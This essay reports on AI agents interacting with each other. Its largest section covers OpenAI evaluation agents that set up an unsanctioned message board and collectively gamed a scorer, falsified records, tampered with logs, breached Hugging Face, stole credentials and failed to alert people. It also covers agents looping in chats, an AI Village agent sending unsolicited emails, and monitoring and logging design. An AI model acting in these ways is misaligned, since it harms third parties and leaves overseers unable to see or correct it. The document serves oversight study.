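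In Masters of Scale's *Can an AI agent be your CEO?*, Ratliff recalls setting off a security alert by logging into the agents' email from his phone. Megan Flores, the agent in charge of marketing, contacted Kyle about it without being told to. The two spoke by phone, decided that someone had broken in, and told everyone to change their passwords. Contacting a colleague about an alert was sensible, but neither agent first asked Ratliff whether he had logged in.

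### Nights at the shop

Anthropic's shop, run by an agent called Claudius, began as a fridge in the company's San Francisco office and later expanded to New York and London. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which the company upgraded Claudius from an older model to Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. It also added a manager, Seymour Cash, built on the same model, and a Slack channel where the two could discuss strategy. Cash could set sales targets, and Claudius had to report back.

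Anthropic's staff sometimes woke to find that the agents had been chatting all night and drifted into "eternal transcendence". In the published extract, Cash announces an "ultimate final achievement" of $527 and an infinite pipeline across four continents. Claudius calls this the absolute pinnacle and replies with its own "ultimate final" confirmation. Both agents give the duration as 12 hours and 47 minutes, though that is their own figure.

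The exchange had begun as work, and it still included a revenue figure and a count of notes written, but neither agent had any decision left to make. In each message, one agent congratulated the other and declared the matter finished, and the other replied anyway.

Cash was supposed to keep Claudius in check. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, tripled refunds and doubled store credits. When an employee proposed a contract to lock in a price for January's onions, both agents were ready to agree until another employee told them that a 1958 law bans such contracts. Anthropic attributes the agents' shared blind spots to their running on the same model. A third agent, which designed and sold merchandise, was more useful, probably because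 it had a separate job.

Firmer instructions eventually stopped most of the night-time rambling, although Anthropic doesn't publish the wording or count the nights or relapses. Ratliff's outing is one conversation from months of work, and Chang held one dinner. People told these stories because they were entertaining, so the stories can't show how often agents in private rooms drift, or how often they have a short, dull exchange and stop.

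### When a model talks to a copy of itself

Controlled tests give a better idea of how often this happens. Anthropic's May 2025 system card (a technical report on a new model) for Claude Opus 4 covers 200 conversations, each 30 turns long, between two copies of the model. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, an online summary of this kind of test, gives a typical opening instruction: "You may act freely in this open-ended context".

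In 90–100% of the conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness or the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by the thirtieth turn most had turned to cosmic unity, often using Sanskrit, near-empty messages or emoji, including 2,725 spirals in one transcript. The word "eternal", which had also come up in the shop, appeared in 99.5% of transcripts, an average of 54 times in each.

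Anthropic called the end point a "spiritual bliss" attractor, meaning a state that conversations tended to settle into. Later accounts sometimes overstate how often conversations reached it. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) applies the 90% figure to the whole progression, but Anthropic gives it only for the philosophical opening.

The system card also gives a figure that is more relevant to the shop, where the agents had jobs. In automated safety tests that gave Claude Opus 4 a specific task or role, it entered the same state within 50 turns in about 13% of interactions, much less often than it did without a task.

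Anthropic had not trained the model to do this and did not claim to know the cause. One proposed explanation, which Ko and Geiping credit to Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, is that small biases build up. If a model tends to answer warmth with slightly more warmth, two copies talking to each other will each add to it, whereas a person will usually change the subject or leave.

Suppose each message is 5% more effusive than the last. The tone would be 1.4 times as strong as at the start after seven messages, and 4.3 times after 30. The real process is surely less regular, but compounding like this would explain why short exchanges look normal and long ones do not. It also fits the shop, where each agent tried to outdo the other's praise.

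Another result in the system card supports this explanation. When Anthropic allowed the copies to end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they typically had not reached the spiritual stage. The original set-up required them to reply to every message, even a goodbye. An assistant in a group thread may be in much the same position if every new message triggers a run and it hasn't been told that it may stay silent.

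Ratliff raised a different objection, telling Clearer Thinking that nobody can interpret such a conversation without seeing the full prompt, and that Anthropic had not released the one it used for the shop. A single mention of being philosophical in the prompt might be enough to produce such a conversation. His own agents, which mostly ran on recent versions of Claude, were told to act as start-up employees and stuck to start-up talk. But they usually talked for no more than an hour, while the exchange at the shop seems to have lasted nearly thirteen hours.

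The prompt probably affects where a conversation goes more than whether it becomes repetitive. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025), two models replied to each other starting from a seed sentence, with no system instructions or shared memory, and many of the conversations became repetitive. The 50-token limit on every reply, which often cut them off mid-sentence, may have contributed to the repetition.

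### Tests on newer models

Claude Opus 4's successors don't all drift to the same subject. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions* gives results for seven Claude models, with 200 conversations each. Consciousness was the most common main topic for Sonnet 4 (about 72% of conversations) and Opus 4 (about 35%). For Opus 4.6, released in 2026, it was "performativity" (about 46%), and for Haiku 4.5 it was the conversation itself (about 50%). The 35% for Opus 4 is consistent with the earlier 90–100%, because a conversation can touch on consciousness without having it as its main topic.

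The spiritual ending still occurs, both in Claude and in other companies' models. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) sorted dialogues into six phases and counted the last two as spiritual bliss. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B all reached those phases in the first half of the dialogue and stayed there. Sonnet 4.5 did the sorting, even though it was one of the models being tested. Anthropic also used it as one of the two models in the shop's second phase, which makes the night-time exchanges less surprising.

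Ko and Geiping tested whether other kinds of conversation settle down too. They had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. As in the Moltbook studies, they compared the meanings of the replies numerically. Two copies of the same model tended to end up in a range of meanings characteristic of that model, whatever the topic.

One of Ko and Geiping's measures is weaker evidence than it appears. It divides the average squared distance between a model's final replies and those of its nearest neighbour by the spread of the model's own replies. That distance always includes the spread of both models' replies, so the score cannot fall below one, yet Ko and Geiping treat a score above one as a sign that the two are separate. Two equally varied models that ended in the same place would score 2. The eight models scored between 1.50 and 4.08, and four scored below 2. The repeated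 runs are more convincing, because selected models returned to similar regions in three separate runs. The general pattern also held when the researchers replaced the debating roles with neutral ones.

When different models debated, they influenced each other unequally. Claude Haiku drew its partners towards its habits, such as commenting on the conversation, while GPT-4.1 nano was especially easy to influence. In a room like Chang's, where owners may have chosen different models, where the conversation goes could therefore depend on which models are in it. Nobody seems to have tested this with 14 agents, and results from pairs may not carry over to larger groups.

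### Ways to end the conversation

Chang set the time limit before the agents started talking, so it would have worked even if everybody at the table had forgotten about the chat. But it did not limit the number of messages, one of the things she was worried about. If each of the 14 agents had posted every ten seconds, they would have produced 2,520 messages in half an hour.

A budget limits spending, but it stops the assistants talking only once the money is gone. At Ratliff's 20 cents a message, a $30 balance allows 150 messages and a $300 balance allows 1,500, so an owner who buys more credits for useful work also pays for a longer chat. If the same credits cover everything the assistant does, an argument over venues can use up what it needs to answer an urgent email.

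A person can stop an exchange for the right reason, but only after noticing it. Ratliff's agents had been planning their outing for two hours, and Anthropic's staff were asleep. Someone who is watching can still decide badly. In *Agents of Chaos*, the owner shut down an agent over a loop that a person was causing.

Ratliff later tried limiting how often each agent could speak. He first told them in their prompts to contribute to a given conversation only once or twice. For meetings, his technical adviser, Maty Bohacek, wrote a script that gave each agent a fixed number of turns. Masters of Scale reports that the script ended the meeting at once if any agent exceeded its limit. With two turns each, five agents could have sent at most ten messages about the outing, which would have cost around $2.

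The script doesn't depend on the agents' judgment or on anyone being awake, but it would cut off useful exchanges, such as Doug's lesson to Mira on downloading papers. Somebody also has to choose the number of turns in advance, which is easier for a meeting with an agenda than for a thread that stays open.

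## The message board OpenAI's agents made for themselves

At the dinner party, the start-up and the shop, a person had set up the place where the agents talked. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI set up their own message board without permission and used it to organise an attack on another company. These agents were taking part in a test of how well OpenAI's models could break into software, not working as anyone's assistants, and OpenAI had meant each one to work alone. OpenAI had trained the models, launched the agents and ran the computers they used, so it held every role that would have let someone oversee the board, but nobody there was doing so.

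The agents also had a difficult goal, unlike most of those on Moltbook. The fullest account of their behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of its three investigators came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and the third from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI published its own incident report on the same day, 26 August.

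### A board full of stuck agents

From 7 July, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking exercises. In each one, the agent had to break into a program through one particular flaw and bring back a hidden string of text as proof. Some exercises were impossible because the flaw didn't allow a break-in. OpenAI reports that no model has solved 198 of the 898 exercises, or 22%. Those 198 made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the board, so the board mostly attracted agents that were stuck.

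The main board began on the evening of 8 July, when one of OpenAI's agents asked for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. METR counts roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of 13 July. About half of the items it could classify shared information or ideas, and a quarter were questions or requests. Nearly 25,000 messages were replies or notes to a particular agent, whereas most posts on Moltbook received no answer.

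The agents mainly wanted a general way to cheat. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood investigator, writes in a summary of the full report that within four hours they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any exercise. But they believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the answer, and the board's biggest projects over the following days were attempts to defeat that check. OpenAI had never put such a check in place, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed. Anyone at OpenAI who knew how the scoring worked could have corrected the mistake, but no such person was reading the board.

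The agents divided up the work. METR estimates that one long-running agent gave out about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that could be traced back to it. Some agents accepted almost certain failure on their own exercise to run a risky experiment for the others. METR believes the group achieved things that no single agent could have. It also says that the agents never found the general cheat they were looking for, and that it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped them and how much distracted them.

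### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other companies and researchers. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran commands on 41 of its data-processing workers, took passwords and keys, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI. About 700 agents took part. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in.

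Most of the agents were interested mainly in the scorer, not in answers to their exercises. METR had a model label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model identified interest in the scorer as a motive for 97 of them and as the main motive for about 60. For roughly 30, the main motive was finding solutions or other agents' records. METR did not have time to check these labels carefully, and it warns that the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

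The agents often recognized that they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it." METR found one agent that refused to take part and a few that limited what they did.

Agents on the board occasionally restrained one another. One asked whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access. Another vetoed this as social engineering, meaning the manipulation of a person, and the first agent did not send the email. Yet the agent that vetoed the email had found the first working Hugging Face credentials and shared them with everyone. Another time, an agent announced a riskier plan, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none arrived. The agents had invented a form of approval, but only agents taking part in the same attack could refuse it.

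### Why no agent told a person

METR searched all of its transcripts, about 1,300 records of what each agent reasoned and did, for signs that an agent had considered alerting a person to the cheating or hacking. It found ten passages and judged three to six of them to be real examples. None of the agents in those examples tried to tell anyone.

According to the model METR used to analyse these examples, some agents reasoned that reporting the problem was not their task. Others noted that they had no user to tell. METR adds that these agents did not look for another way to report it. A few posted warnings on the board instead, including one that called for urgent containment after seeing a private key in a log.

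The true number may be somewhat higher, because the search could find only what agents had written down, and a similar automated search for falsified records missed at least one known case. Even so, an overseer relying on the agents to report one another would have heard nothing.

The agents rarely seemed to be hiding from people. METR found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, but those were small tests of ways to fool the scorer. The messages on the board were mostly in English, though abbreviated and hard to follow. OpenAI could have read them, and some of its staff had already seen an earlier board.

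### Eight weeks from first sighting to explanation

Agents had been leaving each other notes on OpenAI's systems since May. The dates below come mostly from OpenAI's report.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training posts a request for a missing file, the first known message |
| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using the board, and others reaching the internet without permission |
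| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to the board; on-call staff advise that the evaluation need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Heavy agent traffic knocks out the service that hosts the board; OpenAI rebuilds it, which erases the messages |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking evaluations |
| 8 July | Agents create new boards |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face, which then shuts them out |
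| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads it to stop the evaluation |
| 20 July | OpenAI links the attack to its agents and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

Staff first saw the message board about eight weeks before OpenAI understood what its agents had done. They could see the board and stop the agents, but they didn't grasp what the messages meant. The staff who responded on 27 June had connected the board to a hacking evaluation two weeks before the attack. Yet OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incidents still did not know about the board when the company rebuilt the service in July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings.

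Hugging Face had to investigate without knowing whose agents they were. It reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). It reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

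Agents had gone on to break into more of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which triggered the alert of 19 July. While responding, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and its records also contained the name of an OpenAI server. The two companies could match the events only by comparing their records.

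OpenAI now plans to have software read its agents' reasoning during training and testing and send serious alerts to staff around the clock. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI claims its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but the company made this judgment knowing what to look for. People received an alert in June and let the evaluation continue, so the rule about pausing may matter more than the earlier warning.

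### How the investigators read the record

The three investigators, Hjalmar Wijk, Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt, worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits, from the end of July to the middle of August. They began with about 80 transcripts and soon had 285. To find out how much was missing, they picked 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack and looked for the agents that had written them, but found only three. A larger check by OpenAI suggested that the collection covered roughly 30% of the activity.

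OpenAI then supplied almost 1,200 transcripts, chosen with a simple search for agents that had used the board. The investigators already had some of them. This time, they traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that produced them and found the probable author of six more. The transcripts available before the third visit covered only a minority of the evidence, but METR concludes that the final collection of about 1,300 holds a little over 90% of the activity on the main board.

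Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far too much for three people to read. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading and checked selected passages themselves. This used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI, or around $300 per transcript. The model's analysis came to well over a thousand pages.

METR acknowledges weaknesses in this method. The model overlooked a large amount of data in one draft chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, it did not make clear that an agent's conduct had been malicious and deceptive. A second copy of the model reviewed the case for the investigators and suggested that the first had been too harsh, partly because the agent had the board's approval. METR thinks a competent person with enough time would have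 avoided most of the errors, but no person could have done the work in six days.

Critics have pointed out that GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, running about 5% of the agents. A model willing to help its peers cheat might also cover for them. The investigators say they noticed no lies but could not rule them out. A model from another company would have been a better check, at least on a sample, though METR doesn't say whether it could have used one.

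The investigation's independence is also open to question. OpenAI chose the dates and agreed to seven questions, which left out how well its safeguards had worked and how it had responded. It could remove non-public information from the report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. The investigators could not run the research model behind about 95% of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had shut it down. METR also admits that its wish for companies to keep inviting outsiders in affected some decisions about drafting and redaction. However, METR took no payment beyond the credits, and OpenAI twice invited it back to see more data. METR also says that it noted in the report any removal by OpenAI that was important to its conclusions.

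The counts of agents and messages are well supported, because the investigators could trace individual messages to the agents that posted them. The findings about motives are less certain, since they depend on how a model interpreted other models' reasoning. The timeline of what OpenAI's staff knew is mostly the company's own account, which METR had no mandate to check. Much of it is embarrassing to OpenAI, which makes it more believable, but outsiders can't tell whether it is complete.

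### What carries over to personal assistants

Few owners of AI assistants will run anything like OpenAI's test. OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards for it, and an internal research model trained to be highly persistent did most of the damage. The agents' job was hacking, many had impossible exercises, and some could keep working for days. They also had good reason to pool their efforts, because they were near-identical copies with similar tasks. Assistants with different owners, models and tasks have much less in common. Even at OpenAI, only a small minority of the agents launched used the board.

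In early tests, OpenAI found that its own products' software and standing instructions could make agents over 100 times less likely to break into systems during the same exercises. This is encouraging for people who use those products, but less so for someone who runs an OpenAI model in OpenClaw, under different instructions.

Other agents may also tend to improvise channels. OpenAI trains its leading models to work with other agents through an official tool, and it believes this taught some of them to use unofficial channels as well. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public, also took part in the message board, although without its usual protections. According to METR, people have reported improvised boards among other companies' agents too. Assistants already share places where they can leave text for one another, such as calendars, documents and code repositories, so they could form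 a lasting thread even if their owners keep them off Moltbook.

Many of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same time early on 12 July, but their messages remained. METR saw signs that a later group found the board after 13 July and adopted the earlier group's habit of signing messages. On 19 July, agents using a different model found material the attackers had left behind and used it to regain control of part of OpenAI's systems.

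Some of the agents at OpenAI noted that they had no user to tell. A personal assistant has an owner, and usually a chat window for reaching them, but that helps only if the assistant treats trouble in a thread as worth reporting.

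## Logs: what to record, who keeps it and who reads it

A log is a stored record of what an agent read, wrote and did, and under whose authority. No agent on OpenAI's message board told a person what was happening, so investigators had to work it out from stored records. Most conversations between assistants leave much less complete records. The site operator usually has the posts, and each owner may have a transcript of one assistant's side, but nobody has both.

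### One message, fully recorded

In this invented example, Lena, a freelance designer, has an assistant that manages her calendar. On 3 March she installs a skill for an agents' forum. Early on 12 March, while she is asleep, the assistant comments there: "Thanks, this fixed my calendar too." A full record of that comment might look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent | Lena's assistant, run 212, with the name and version of its model |
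| Owner | Lena, who confirmed the forum account by email on 3 March |
| Permission | Forum skill and key, both from 3 March; no approval for this comment |
| Trigger | Heartbeat at 04:10:00 |
| Read | Lena's instruction and memory files; the forum's routine, version of 11 March; 20 posts, including a stranger's calendar tip with a link |
| Wrote | The comment, at 04:11:05 |
| Did next | Opened the link at 04:11:14; sent three months of appointments to the linked page at 04:11:27; reported HEARTBEAT_OK |

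Visitors to the forum see only the comment, which is polite and gives a moderator no reason to remove it. The full record shows that 22 seconds later the assistant sent Lena's appointments to a stranger. It also shows that the assistant thanked the stranger for a fix it had not yet tried, which may have made the link look safer to the next agent.

Somebody investigating the leak would need the other entries too. The permission entry shows that Lena installed the skill nine days earlier and had approved nothing since. The forum's operator might have added a line to the routine on 11 March telling agents to try each other's fixes. Without a record of the routine's version, an investigator could blame Lena's own files for that instruction. The run number helps detect forgery, because a comment posted with a copied key has no matching run.

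Even this record can't show why the model opened the link, because it lists everything in the context window, and most of that may not have influenced the model. An investigator could run the model again without the stranger's post and see whether it still opens the link. That test requires the exact text the model received, rather than a summary.

Keeping the exact text takes little storage. Dube and colleagues estimated that one Moltbook agent takes in about 25,300 tokens of fixed text each time it wakes. At that rate, an assistant that wakes 336 times a week takes in 8.5 million tokens of fixed text, which is about 34 megabytes at four characters a token, or roughly ten phone photographs. Most of this text is the same each time, so the program can save each version of a file once and then record only its hash, a short code computed from the contents that changes if the contents do.

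### Keeping the log away from the agent

OpenClaw already stores transcripts with much of this information, but on the machine where the agent runs commands. An agent that can delete files may be able to delete its own history, either on an attacker's instructions or while tidying up. Investigators from METR and Redwood found that agents at OpenAI had tried to tamper with logs as part of their efforts to fool the scorer.

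Logs are commonly protected by putting the hash of each entry into the next one. If somebody alters Tuesday's entry, its hash no longer matches the one in Wednesday's. An agent with enough access could still recalculate the whole chain, so the program must also send the latest hash to a place that the agent's credentials don't reach. These hashes reveal tampering but don't prevent it, so the owner also needs a full copy elsewhere to avoid losing the log.

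### Identifiers, logs and live monitoring

Researchers had proposed most of these records before Moltbook existed. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) examines three measures, mainly for agents that a company runs on behalf of its customers.

An agent identifier shows others that they are dealing with an agent, and possibly which one. In a request to a website, it could be an extra line that the website's software reads. The identifier can also link to an "agent card" that lists the agent's tools, goals and past incidents, and the people and companies behind it.

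An activity log records an agent's inputs and outputs. The company that runs the agent can keep one, and so can each service the agent uses. The company's log is better for understanding the agent as a whole, while a service's log is better for understanding the agent's effect on that service. Logs can range in detail from a summary to a record of everything the agent did.

Real-time monitoring software checks the agent's activity as it happens and can block an action or alert someone. Because it has to decide immediately, it works best for clear rules, such as a ban on certain tools or on sending out sensitive data. It can also combine information about several agents, which helps because thousands of agents moving files together could bring down a server, even if one agent doing so would be harmless.

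Lena's assistant fits this scheme poorly, because she runs it herself. For such agents, Chan and colleagues suggest that websites and other services could refuse access to any agent without an identifier. They acknowledge that an agent can still pass for human by using a website's ordinary pages. They also note that if the most useful services accept only agents from approved companies, people may have to use those companies even if the companies log far too much.

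*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes identity binding from agent IDs. Identity binding links an agent to a person or company that can answer for it. A trusted intermediary could keep the name private and release it for a legal claim. An agent ID identifies one running copy of an agent and can link it to any helper agents it starts. Existing login tokens do some of this, but only within one service, and they don't cover agents that deal with each other directly.

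The third part is certification, in which an auditor might confirm which tools an agent can use, or that a person regularly reviews its actions. The 2025 paper gives TRUSTe as a cautionary example. The company certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them, and a 2009 study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a way to trace an agent's owner without registering every agent, which would be a huge task. An investigator puts a distinctive piece of text, called a canary, where a troublesome agent will read it. The company that supplies the agent's model then searches its customers' traffic for the canary to find the account running the agent. In tests on real agents, simple canaries worked almost perfectly when nobody was trying to evade them. For hostile owners, the researchers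 designed canaries that depend on meaning rather than exact words, and these withstood paraphrasing.

The method works, like prompt injection, because agents read whatever strangers put in front of them. But it needs a company that can search the traffic, so it would not find someone who runs a model at home.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, with research on agent security and identity among its three priorities, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative*. The same month, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asked the public how agents could keep tamper-proof logs of what they did and intended, and how to tie each action to a person's authorization. The planned project would start with agents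 inside firms that control both the agents and the systems they use. It would leave outside agents from untrusted sources for later, so it would not initially cover a place like Moltbook.

NIST received more than 600 responses. On 27 October 2026, Booth and three co-authors published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they cover agents used by both consumers and firms. Under the principles, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and access that is minimal, temporary and easy to withdraw. It should also leave a tamper-evident record that it cannot alter.

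NIST acknowledges that current technology doesn't fully meet every principle. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, describes the infrastructure for detecting and remedying agents' harmful behaviour as less mature. Better identification would help an investigator find Lena after her assistant misbehaved, but it would not alert her to the misbehaviour at ten past four.

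### The AI Village: full records, unwanted email

The AI Village is a good test of what logs can do, because its operator publishes them. Sage, a non-profit, started it in April 2025 by giving four AI agents a computer, a group chat and the goal of raising as much money for charity as they could. It ran them for hours every day, changed their goal from time to time, and let the public replay what each agent did.

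On Christmas Day 2025, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5, whose goal was to do random acts of kindness, decided to thank famous programmers by email. One was Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go, who responded with a furious public post. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, reconstructed the episode within a day. He couldn't easily find it on the replay page, so he downloaded the data behind the page and had a coding agent search it. Gizmodo also called the archive a headache to use in *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent's Unsolicited Act of Kindness*.

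| Time (UTC) | What the agent reported |
|---|---|
| 18:37:38 | It has found Pike's address in the public record of a code change and typed it into an email |
| 18:39:29 | It has added the subject line |
| 18:42:26 | It has typed the six-paragraph message but not sent it |
| 18:43:34 | It has sent the message |

The agent checked that the email had gone, noting that a confirmation had appeared and that its sent folder had grown from 58 to 59 messages. The timeline doesn't show the agent checking whether Pike would want to hear from it.

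Anyone watching would have had almost six minutes to stop the message. They could also have acted earlier, because the agent had emailed two other programmers, one half an hour before and the other 15 minutes after that. But the agents could send email without approval from anyone at Sage, and nobody was necessarily reading their published plans.

Sage had already missed a better opportunity to act. On 21 November, it published an article about some 300 emails that its agents had sent to charities and games journalists in two weeks. Most contained errors or made-up information, and the agents had invented most of the addresses. So Sage had read the logs, found the problem and written about it 34 days before Pike received his email. Adam Binksmith, the project's co-creator, later admitted that the team should probably have changed the agents' instructions sooner. After Christmas, the team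 told the agents to stop sending unsolicited email.

Complaints seem to have changed what the agents did. It's FOSS's *F\*\*\* You! Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious* quotes the project's own summary, in which agents sent hundreds of unsolicited emails and two programmers, Dan Abramov and Guido van Rossum, complained. The summary then describes the agents' move to projects based on consent as if it had been their own idea. Binksmith's account gives more credit to the new instructions.

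The logs didn't protect Pike, but people could use them to find out quickly what had happened. They also helped to correct a misunderstanding. The email was signed "Claude Opus 4.5", and some people were angry with Anthropic, which had nothing to do with the experiment. The signature also included the AI Village's name and web address, but readers evidently noticed the model's name first. An identifier should therefore make the responsible person or organisation at least as prominent as the model.

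One episode can't show that logs never prevent harm. If somebody at Sage had read a transcript and stopped an email before it was sent, there would have been no angry recipient and probably no news story.

### Two hundred thousand items a day

The AI Village's operator reacted late even with only a few agents to oversee. On a large forum, nobody could read everything. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) observes that agents can automatically produce detailed records of their work, but at a speed and scale that traditional monitoring can't match.

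Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 8.0 million posts and comments from 40 days on Moltbook, or about 200,000 a day. At 10 seconds each, reading a day's items would take 557 hours, a full day's work for 70 people. On the busiest day, agents wrote 2.2 million comments, which would need 764 readers at the same pace. Ten seconds would also be far too short to spot the danger in a comment like the one from Lena's assistant.

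Owners could share the work of reading the logs. On early Moltbook, an agent could write at most 98 posts and comments a day, which its owner could have read in about 16 minutes. But many owners bought an assistant to save time, and they could not learn from the posts alone what else it had done.

A language model can read far faster than a person. A typical Moltbook post has about 200 tokens, so a day's items come to about 40 million tokens. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, a model could read them all for $40. Adding 25,300 tokens of private files and instructions to each item would raise the cost to about $5,100 a day. Meta could easily afford that, but it doesn't have those files.

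False alarms are a bigger problem than the cost. Suppose one item in 1,000 is dangerous, and an automated reader catches 95% of those but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. On an average day it would flag 190 dangerous items and about 2,000 harmless ones. At two minutes each, checking them would take 73 hours, which is a day's work for nine people instead of 70. But more than nine in ten flags would be mistakes, and people who see mostly mistakes may stop looking carefully.

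An automated reader can also make the errors it is supposed to catch. A post can contain instructions aimed at the reader, and the reader may favor the agent it is reading about, as METR's did. Simple rules in ordinary software avoid both problems. A rule against sending calendar data to an unfamiliar address would have stopped the leak from Lena's assistant without any need to interpret the comment.

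Sampling can instead help an operator judge whether a new rule is working. A random 1% of Moltbook's items is 2,000 a day, which one person could skim in under six hours. If 10% of the items were spam, a day's sample would usually give an estimate between 8.7% and 11.3%, which is precise enough for this purpose.

A small random sample is likely to miss rare events. If each of the 93 apparent credentials in the Moltbook collection appeared once, a 1% sample would contain about one of them. Sampling single messages also separates a comment from the post it answers and from what the agent did next. It would be better to sample whole runs or threads, and to check every action of certain kinds, such as an assistant's first email to a stranger. Chan and colleagues similarly argue for monitoring riskier activities more closely.

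### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets detailed requirements for logs and human oversight, but only for "high-risk" systems. These include AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a place at school, and AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products.

Article 12 requires such systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under Article 19, the provider, roughly the company that puts the system on the market, must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for the deployer, the person or organisation using the system. The deployer must also assign oversight to people with the necessary skill, training and authority. Under Article 14, the system must allow those people to understand its limits, guard against trusting it too much, disregard its output and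 stop it.

Articles 14 and 26 deal with the problem Sage had, since they require both a record and somebody with the authority to act. But the duties will not apply until 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The original dates were in August 2026 and August 2027.

Even then, they would not apply to most assistants in group threads. Article 3(4) excludes anyone using AI for a personal, non-professional activity from its definition of "deployer", so someone whose assistant only manages family appointments has no duties under Article 26. Lena uses hers for work and probably counts as a deployer, but managing a calendar or posting on a forum is not a high-risk use. If she had the assistant rank job applicants, the duties could apply to that work. The law could then require a log of the ranking but not of the calendar work, even if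 the assistant used the same memory and credentials for both.

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. It advises organisations to limit an agent's autonomy and access from the start, make people accountable for it by setting points at which they must approve its actions, test and monitor it, and inform and train its users. Unlike the AI Act's duties on logs, this advice applies whether or not the use is high-risk, so it would cover an office assistant that joins a group chat. But the framework is voluntary, and it is written for organisations, not for people running an assistant at home.

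### Whose private life is in the log

A log that could explain the leak from Lena's assistant would also contain her calendar, instructions and habits. As assistants do more for people, information about an agent reveals more about its owner. Chan and colleagues warn that companies and governments could use such records for surveillance, which may be easier than watching people directly because much of the agents' activity passes through a few companies.

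In a group thread, the log also covers people who never agreed to be recorded. Lena's copy would include whatever other assistants had written about their owners. The AI Village's emails carried a warning that it published all conversations by default, so Pike could not have replied privately to an unsolicited message. Logs can also leak. Chan and colleagues wrote in 2025 that a leaked history could help attackers choose valuable targets and learn which websites an agent visits, so they know where to plant instructions.

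One reply is to monitor without storing anything. In 2024, some companies offered business customers a "no-logging" service, though Google's service kept records for 72 hours. This kind of monitoring might have blocked the transfer of Lena's calendar, but if it had missed the transfer, nobody could have worked out later what went wrong.

Another reply is to collect more data only where the danger is greater. The US commodity trading regulator, for example, identifies individual traders only above a certain volume. This is sensible for trading but harder to apply to conversation, because the same run can include both a harmless thank-you and the theft of calendar data.

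The most promising reply is to restrict access to the log while keeping it complete. Researchers might see only totals, and an investigator might see records without names. Anyone who needed identifiable records would have to give a compelling reason, and perhaps get approval from an independent adjudicator. Lena could keep the full log while the forum stored only the hashes. If another owner complained, she could release the entries for one night, and the forum could check them against the hashes to see whether she had edited them since it stored the hashes. If she refused, or claimed to have lost the log, only a court or regulator could insist.

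Owners sometimes have good reasons to act anonymously, for instance when they report wrongdoing at work. The 2025 paper therefore accepts that linking agents to legal identities will not be appropriate for every use.

### Investigating what went wrong

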